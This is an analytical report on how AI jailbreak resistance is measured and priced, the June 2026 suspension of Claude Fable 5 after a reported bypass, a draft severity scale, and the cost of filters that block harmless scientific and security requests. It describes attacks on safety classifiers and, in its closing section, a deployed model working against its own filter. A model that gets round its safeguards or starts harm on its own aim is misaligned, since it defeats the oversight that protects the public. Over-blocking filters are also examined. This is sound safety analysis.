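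If a combination of these techniques can break the model, finding one by random search probably costs at least $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, or no such combination may exist. The figure also doesn't show which of the two models is stronger. Grok's minimum for biology is the same $14,200 as Fable's for every domain, because the figure depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model.

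The biology results may overstate how well Grok and Gemini resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automatic graders, which missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers had identified, and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every combination's successes, a combination that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall below the 75% threshold. Grading errors can't fully explain the results, though, since expert-chosen combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

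Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the Claude and GPT results. Human reviewers read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chosen at random from attack attempts, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### The Minimal Standard and what it leaves out

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues based the standard on what the industry can already do. Every defence a company would need is publicly described and in use at other developers, so they regard a failure as avoidable.

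Passing is a much weaker claim because the standard covers only fixed attacks, including ones with a scripted follow-up message. It leaves out methods that repeatedly query the target and adapt to the results. Timm and colleagues, who give the institute's automated attack as an example, say these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models but would cost too much to run across their whole test. They also tested only chat, not agents that use tools over many steps.

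These omissions make a large difference. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. It had also made progress towards one for Fable 5. The results are compatible because FAR.AI tested Sol only after OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks, and the institute's testers could adapt to the model they were testing. But someone who read only the leaderboard might conclude that breaking GPT-5.6 costs at least $14,200, even though a skilled team had broken earlier versions several times, sometimes within hours.

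The contrast is even greater with the institute's automated attack, whose queries cost $330 against the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those filters are an earlier generation of the same kind of defence that protects Fable 5. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can spend less than the minimum cost of a random search.

The leaderboard also tests each system as a whole, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from filters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's model with and without its biology filters. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, gave each version a set of requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. An early version without filters rarely refused, while every version with the full safeguards withheld help throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new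 version that refused every request even without the filters.

A test of the complete system would have missed that problem, because the filters hid the weakness of the layer beneath them. The weakness would have mattered a great deal if an attacker had gotten past the filters, but SecureBio's test did not measure how hard getting past them would be.

### Newer measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since FAR.AI's tests in June and July, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the first leaderboard results no longer describe their best systems. More recent independent tests mostly report success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

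| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 35 attempts to get one harmful answer from GPT-6.2 Astra on biology and about 16 to get one from Gemini 4 Neon. Finding a method that works across a whole domain is much harder, so these figures are consistent with the hundreds of thousands of queries used in the institute's attack.

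Such averages also hide large differences between attackers. In Gray Swan's public challenge of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successful attempts each. Some of the difference between participants reflects effort, since a person who tries once and leaves is unlikely to succeed. It also suggests that people who find a working method keep using it.

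Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on December 1. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score high simply by refusing everything. Like the Minimal Standard, though, a test of common techniques is better at exposing weak safeguards than at measuring strong ones.

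Any of these results can go out of date even if no new model is released. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio gave models the same 542 biology prompts repeatedly over a month. Most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% within days. Such a large change in what a system lets through could also affect its resistance to attack, so an evaluation needs to include its date as well as the model's name.

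### What a price omits

The $330 spent on the attack on Claude's filters covered only queries. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. At $100 an hour, four 40-hour weeks of that researcher's time would cost $16,000, nearly 50 times the price of the queries. FAR.AI's figures also exclude the cost of building its tools, so a first-time attacker would pay far more than any of these prices.

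The prices may overstate what later attackers pay, because a jailbreak can be reused until the developer fixes it. If a jailbreak that cost $330 to find produces 1,000 harmful answers, each answer costs 33 cents. Someone who gets the jailbreak from a friend or a public forum pays nothing to find it, as with the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Measures of the cost of a first jailbreak therefore matter most for developers who quickly find and fix the jailbreaks in circulation.

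Prices also change while the safeguards stay the same. FAR.AI's estimates are proportional to the cost of each query, so if that cost halved every year, its $14,200 estimate would fall to about $1,800 in three years. Better AI models may reduce the expert time needed to develop an attack, which would lower the institute's figures in hours. The number of queries is less sensitive to prices. It is also a useful measure for defenders, because each query gives account-level monitoring another chance to detect the attacker.

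## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

The hours, queries and dollars spent finding a jailbreak measure how hard it is to find, but not how much harm it could do. The AI industry had no agreed way to judge that harm in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to force Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release.

### From release to restoration

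Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

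Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose if the model was withdrawn.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

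Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### The case for the directive

The directive cited national-security authorities but gave no details of the concern. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offers an argument for the directive. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the public would in effect have Mythos. On this view, how soon after launch the government learned of a bypass matters more than what Amazon's researchers did with it.

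The directive also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer filters than Fable 5 and is not affected by a way around Fable's filters. Officials may therefore have worried about foreign access to the underlying model as well as the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It also said that the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

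Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. This holds only if the same standard should apply to every model. A government could reasonably hold Fable to a stricter one, because its filters guard abilities that Anthropic had chosen not to release, while a narrow jailbreak of an ordinary model exposes ordinary abilities.

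Which side is right depends on what the technique could have done with harder targets. Amazon's researchers would have reported the same easy vulnerabilities whether the technique worked only on easy, low-risk tasks or also worked on dangerous ones they hadn't tried. The comparison with weaker models can't distinguish between these possibilities. A more informative test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test in either post.

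The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work, and defenders do often write such code to prove that a flaw is real. But shortly after Fable's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's filters should block, which included exploit development as a high-risk activity. By that list, the filters had let through something they were meant to catch, even if weaker models could produce it too.

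### Who produced the evidence

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic:

| Evidence | Produced by | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | Amazon researchers | Descriptions by Anthropic and the press |
| Reasons for the directive | US government | Anthropic's account of a letter without details |
| Comparison with weaker models | Anthropic | Names of models and the overall result |
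| Success rate of the new classifier | Anthropic | One percentage |
| Tests of the old and new safeguards | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | A short verdict, reported by Anthropic |

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. Its claim about weaker models is still fairly credible, because Amazon and the government had the report and could have exposed a false claim by running the same comparison.

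The government may have lifted the controls because officials accepted that the bypass was minor, or because they thought it was serious but were satisfied with the fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which fits either explanation.

CAISI's verdict is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. If that was true of the old safeguards, the verdict gives some support to Anthropic's view that the suspension was a mistake. But outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one without knowing how many hours the researchers spent or which attacks they tried.

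### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic built the classifier in less than three weeks, but it flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

However, the 99% figure describes performance against one known technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. It says very little about techniques that nobody has reported. Suppose that k different techniques get past a filter, and that a searcher would take an average of T hours to find any particular one. If the searcher is equally likely to come across each of them at any time, then

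average time to find the first = T / k

With 20 working techniques, the search takes T/20 hours. Completely blocking one leaves 19, and the search takes T/19 hours, only about 5% longer. If the new classifier also stopped nine others, ten would remain and the search would take twice as long as it did with 20. The value of the fix depends almost entirely on how many unreported techniques it blocks, which a test on the reported technique can't measure.

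The fix may also work against other ways of getting Fable to do what Amazon's report described, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that behaviour. But in the public challenge of February 2025, people soon got past classifiers that had done well against machine-written attacks. A better test would be to let Amazon's researchers look for a new way to get the same behaviour, and to record how long they take.

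The fallback makes the benefit even smaller for the tasks in the report. When the new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so someone who wanted only those results may lose nothing. The fix is useful mainly if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Fable has and Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic said the report had not shown this.

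### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common standard for judging jailbreaks. Developers had no agreed way to decide which reports were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July.

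Software companies have used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that because nobody expects to eliminate jailbreaks, organisations need a shared measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
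|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
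| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if it gives an expert hacker valuable help, even if only someone very good at prompting language models can make it work. The gain is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

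The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. For example, if each level is four times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each score works like a logarithm. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is roughly

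risk = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

This is one interpretation of a scale that Anthropic calls logarithmic only "in spirit". It also helps explain why the draft tells graders to stop and assign CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. A product would be zero in that case, but with an ordinary sum of scores, a useless technique could still collect points for being well known and easy to use.

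The total sets a minimum for the final level. Graders might raise the level if a developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

### How Log4Shell changes level

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic supposes that someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw, and that no other tool could have found it. The jailbreak would then have a high capability gain, because it would have given an attacker something new.

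If the technique worked on this flaw alone, it would score zero for breadth, and its total might seem low for such a dangerous discovery. But the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software among the reasons for raising the final level.

Anthropic then imagines someone using a jailbroken model to find the same flaw, Log4Shell, today. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

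This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, because blocking information that any scanner provides does little good. By the same rule, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and complete.

But a jailbreak's level is a poor guide to whether filters are getting stronger. The Center for AI Safety notes in *AISN #76* that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, has announced an AI tool that matches Mythos's cyber abilities. If attackers could use such a tool freely, even a universal jailbreak of Fable would add little to what they already had, and its level would fall towards zero even though Fable's filters had failed completely. A drop in the number of severe jailbreaks could therefore mean that filters had improved or that other companies had released powerful models with weak safeguards.

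Anthropic wants Fable's filters to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and treats the discovery of easier ones as low-risk. But a classifier can't determine from a request to check some software how hard its flaws will be to find, so Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

### Who assigns the grade

The obvious objection to the scale is that developers would use it to grade their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that developers grade the reports in their own bounties, and the problem matters more here because a grade could influence whether a government acts. The grade depends heavily on capability gain, which Anthropic assessed in Fable's case using tests it ran itself. Anthropic also outlined the scale on the day the controls ended, and its rule about capability gain supports the company's position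 in the dispute.

Anthropic can reply that it published the criteria, asked for criticism, and is developing the scale with other companies, including Amazon, which reported the bypass. If Amazon and Anthropic scored the same jailbreak differently, each would have to explain why. The rule against lowering a level would stop a developer from playing down a finding after scoring it, but would not correct a score that was too low to begin with.

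Independent testing would answer the objection better. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to share new safeguards for testing. CAISI could then measure the capability gain for itself. Outside researchers would still have to take the grade on trust for any jailbreak they can't examine.

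A scale that counts breadth may also underrate jailbreaks aimed at a single dangerous task. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are still dangerous, and report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive cyber operations. The option to raise a level could correct for this, but only if the grader uses it.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A common system would make different companies' grades easier to compare, but the Forum represents the developers, so an independent grader would have to come from elsewhere.

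### Public claims of jailbreaks

Amazon's report was not the only claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new models soon after release, publicly claimed jailbreaks in June and July 2026. Anthropic replied that getting past a model's refusals is different from getting past its classifiers.

That distinction is real, but it is a good defence only where a filter exists. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud, for example, or attempts to make Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model. If no other classifier covers a subject, the model's refusals are the only barrier within the conversation, and someone who gets past them has succeeded completely.

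A screenshot of a harmful-looking answer is weak evidence that a filter has failed. The filter has failed only if it covers the subject, the answer is accurate enough to be useful, and Fable wrote it. A fallback model's answer could look much the same with the notice cropped out. A tester with API access could rule out a fallback by publishing the data returned with the answer, without revealing the technique.

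On June 30 Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor, presumably including those Pliny had claimed earlier. FAR.AI's July results for Fable 5, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, give this some independent support, but the test used mostly public techniques and can't rule out that a new one would work.

If a published technique got past the classifiers, it would receive the top score for discoverability, because any attacker could copy it. The technique Amazon's researchers had was not in general circulation. A jailbreak that appears on social media can therefore be more urgent than an equally powerful one in a private report.

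### Government review and the November pause

The government became more involved in new releases after the suspension. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

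In November Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to make development safe. He argues that the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons from an AI model depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them".

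The same essay announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, which is separate from the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress on safety and security by January. The release pause depends on the state of the filters, so it could continue after training resumes.

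Holding back a finished model costs Anthropic money, so the pause is stronger evidence of what it really thinks of its filters than a favourable test result would be. In June, it judged Fable 5's defences good enough for general release and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks. By November, it did not consider its filters good enough for the general release of its next models.

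A more capable model can do more that other tools can't, so the same bypass would give an attacker more and receive a higher grade on the severity scale, even if the filters were no weaker. A filter that is adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor.

Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters have improved enough. But it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who may be able to question that decision.

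## What stricter filters cost legitimate users

When a filter isn't reliable enough for the model behind it, a developer can make it stricter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. A stricter filter misses fewer attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from students, programmers and scientists.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra strictness a safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

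If a filter has a margin, meaning it also blocks requests somewhat below the dangerous level, an attacker has to get further past it to reach anything dangerous. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score at least 80. If the filter blocks only scores of 80 and above, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points lets almost all the dangerous requests through. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that originally scored below 70, which aren't dangerous. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon reported in June stayed within such a margin, because it let through only routine defensive work.

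A margin helps less against a jailbreak that completely disguises a request. If the jailbreak lowers the score from 90 to 30, the request passes under either threshold.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) | Block |
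| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large fraction, as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Penetration testing is everyday work for many security professionals. Anthropic acknowledges that it differs from a crime mainly in who does it and what authorisation they have, which a classifier can't reliably detect from the request. When Fable blocks an honest penetration tester, the block follows Anthropic's rules, so a count of unintended blocks would not include it.

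### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless ones. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate. Then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = h·c / (h·c + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful request but also blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks one harmful request and about 50 harmless ones, so about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would block about two harmful requests for every harmless one.

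Widening the margin can block many more harmless requests per attack stopped than these averages suggest. Suppose the filter in the first example misses 10% of harmful requests, and a wider margin halves that but raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. For every 100,000 requests, the wider margin blocks 950 more harmless ones and catches, on average, an extra 0.05 harmful ones. That is 19,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught. A developer might still accept this if the harmful request could help someone start an epidemic and most users whose harmless requests are blocked only get a slightly worse answer from a fallback model.

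### How the cost fell

Anthropic's published figures show a steep fall in the share of ordinary traffic that its weapons filters block:

| System | Subjects | Traffic blocked | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than with no filter | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
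| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

The 0.38-point rise that Sharma and colleagues report amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and it comes from a filter covering only one kind of weapon. The rise was larger for harmless chemistry questions.

Cunningham and colleagues' newer system blocked 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% blocked by their own version of the older design. Two intermediate versions blocked even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%, a nearly eightfold difference, but those two figures are less comparable because they come from different subjects, models and samples.

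The computing power needed for filtering fell much more. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filters added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses about a fortieth as much computing power as Cunningham and colleagues' baseline, a single classifier that follows the whole exchange. That baseline used 50% more than the older pair of filters, so the new system uses closer to 1/29 as much as the older pair. If the older pair added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

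These results also show that a filter can become stronger without blocking more harmless requests. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older pair with the single classifier, the rate of high-risk breaks and the share of traffic blocked both fell by about half, though the break rate is based on a small number of breaks.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did. A chemist may therefore trigger the filter much more often than the 0.05% average.

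### How often Fable 5 fell back

The filters on Fable 5 cover far more than weapons questions, and they blocked much more. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower.

A rate per session also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests reported in Constitutional Classifiers++. If every session had 20 requests and blocks came at random, at least one block in 5% of sessions would mean that the filter blocked about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times that rate. In practice, blocks probably cluster in the sessions of people working on biology or security.

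*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers found much higher rates. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The filters stopped Fable on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI, another testing company, reported blocks on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations.

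Vals AI also showed that blocks affected some benchmark scores much more than others. Counting every block as a wrong answer lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set. Fable's filters blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all:

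| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The filter blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, a result the test's author emphasizes. With 15 questions per subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Anthropic had also chosen to block almost all biology at launch, so the filter was mostly working as intended. It blocked no computer security questions, which also fits Anthropic's rules, since they permit educational questions about the subject.

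When several AI agents work together, one blocked request can halt the whole job, according to the same test. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no answer to a blocked request unless they have turned on the fallback.

### What changed in August and September

Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and patients asking about lab results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology remained off limits. Anthropic wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

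Cybersecurity users got some relief in September with Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic reported a 60% cut in false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says its filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It also says Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor.

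A wider margin would normally produce more false positives. Anthropic may have offset this by training a more accurate classifier, but it also changed the rules. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some requests that its predecessor blocked are now allowed. This change helps programmers without making the classifier better at telling attackers from defenders.

The public evidence doesn't show whether either update made the filters easier to bypass. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no miss rate or results from new red-teaming. Its statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 dates from June 30, before the update. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but that covers only the top level of its severity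 scale.

A useful test would be to have the same red team attack one model with the old filter and with the new one, and compare how long each filter takes to break. Without that comparison, a fall in false positives could mean that the classifier improved or that the company accepted more risk.

### Complaints from professionals

Soon after Fable 5's launch, security researchers complained that simple tasks such as code analysis set off its filters, and some blamed keyword matching, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes customers and researchers whose first message was blocked.

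The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report drew more complaints when Fable returned in July. Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("We expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), reports that it blocked programmers' requests even when there was no real threat. Anthropic had warned of this side effect and still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks.

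Complaints like these can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely post about requests that work. But both the complaints and the outside tests indicate that the burden falls mostly on a few professions. Some people in those professions protect everyone else, so blocking them can also reduce safety. If a filter delays a defender who is fixing a serious flaw, attackers have longer to exploit that flaw.

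### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's main answer is to give vetted users a less restricted version of its model. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program and biologists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Either program can give them access to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

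Vetting addresses the base-rate problem. If 1 in 100,000 requests from the public is harmful but only 1 in 10 million from verified laboratories is, a filter equally strict with both groups would block about 100 times as many harmless requests from the laboratories for each harmful one it blocked. Relaxing the filter for laboratories therefore gives up little protection. Vetting also establishes who users are and what they are authorised to do, which a request alone can't.

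The programmes were slow to reach many of the people who needed them. In June, Anthropic had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. The life sciences programme began by invitation only, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, though researchers can now apply. Established organisations can probably prove who they are more easily than students or freelance researchers.

Another objection concerns privacy. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it applied the same rule to Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic is developing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but had not released it when it introduced Mythos 5.2.

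Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves, because someone who steals one may not need a jailbreak. The business technology site VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model days after its launch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes reducing this risk by giving defenders a finished product, such as a patch for a flaw, instead of direct access to the model. This works better for a company that wants its software fixed than for a researcher who needs to explore.

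### Whether filters are cheap

Some security specialists think filters burden defenders without stopping attackers. One of them, Guillemet, told Cyber Daily that safeguards fail against "even the laziest adversary" and that attackers have had equivalent abilities for months. The first claim is too strong for Fable 5, since one of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on it and got no help with harmful cyber requests. The second is harder to rebut. If attackers can get the same help from an unfiltered model, Fable's filters protect very little but hinder honest users just as much.

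Filters against casual misuse impose little burden. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses little computing power and blocks 1 request in 2,000. But that figure is for filters that cover a narrow set of weapons questions, and the AI Security Institute beat filters of that general kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only $330 of queries.

Protection against determined attackers has burdened legitimate users much more. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a wide safety margin, kept customers' data for a month and blocked most biologists from using its best public model. The November release pause, which Johnson says delayed some launches, also affects users who never trigger a filter, and false-positive rates don't include that effect.

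## How a model working against its own filter would differ from an outside attacker

Bounties and outside tests treat the guarded model as something an attacker must get past and then use. But a filter may also have to stop harm that the model starts without any user asking for it. A model might do this because it has an aim of its own, or because it pursues an ordinary task recklessly. Training can also make harmful outputs more common if a check fails to catch them, without the model intending it.

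### The two attackers compared

| | Outside attacker | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Must overcome them | No longer a barrier |
| Knowledge of the filter | Public documents and experiments | Whatever its training data and instructions contain |
| Number of tries | As many as accounts and money allow | One or a few per conversation, but many conversations |
| Memory between tries | Complete | Usually none between conversations |
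| Feedback | Sees each block | Depends on the system's design |
| Penalty for being caught | Loses an account, may face prosecution | The developer can retrain or withdraw every copy |
| Form of the harm | Usually text that a person can use | Text, or an action in a longer task |

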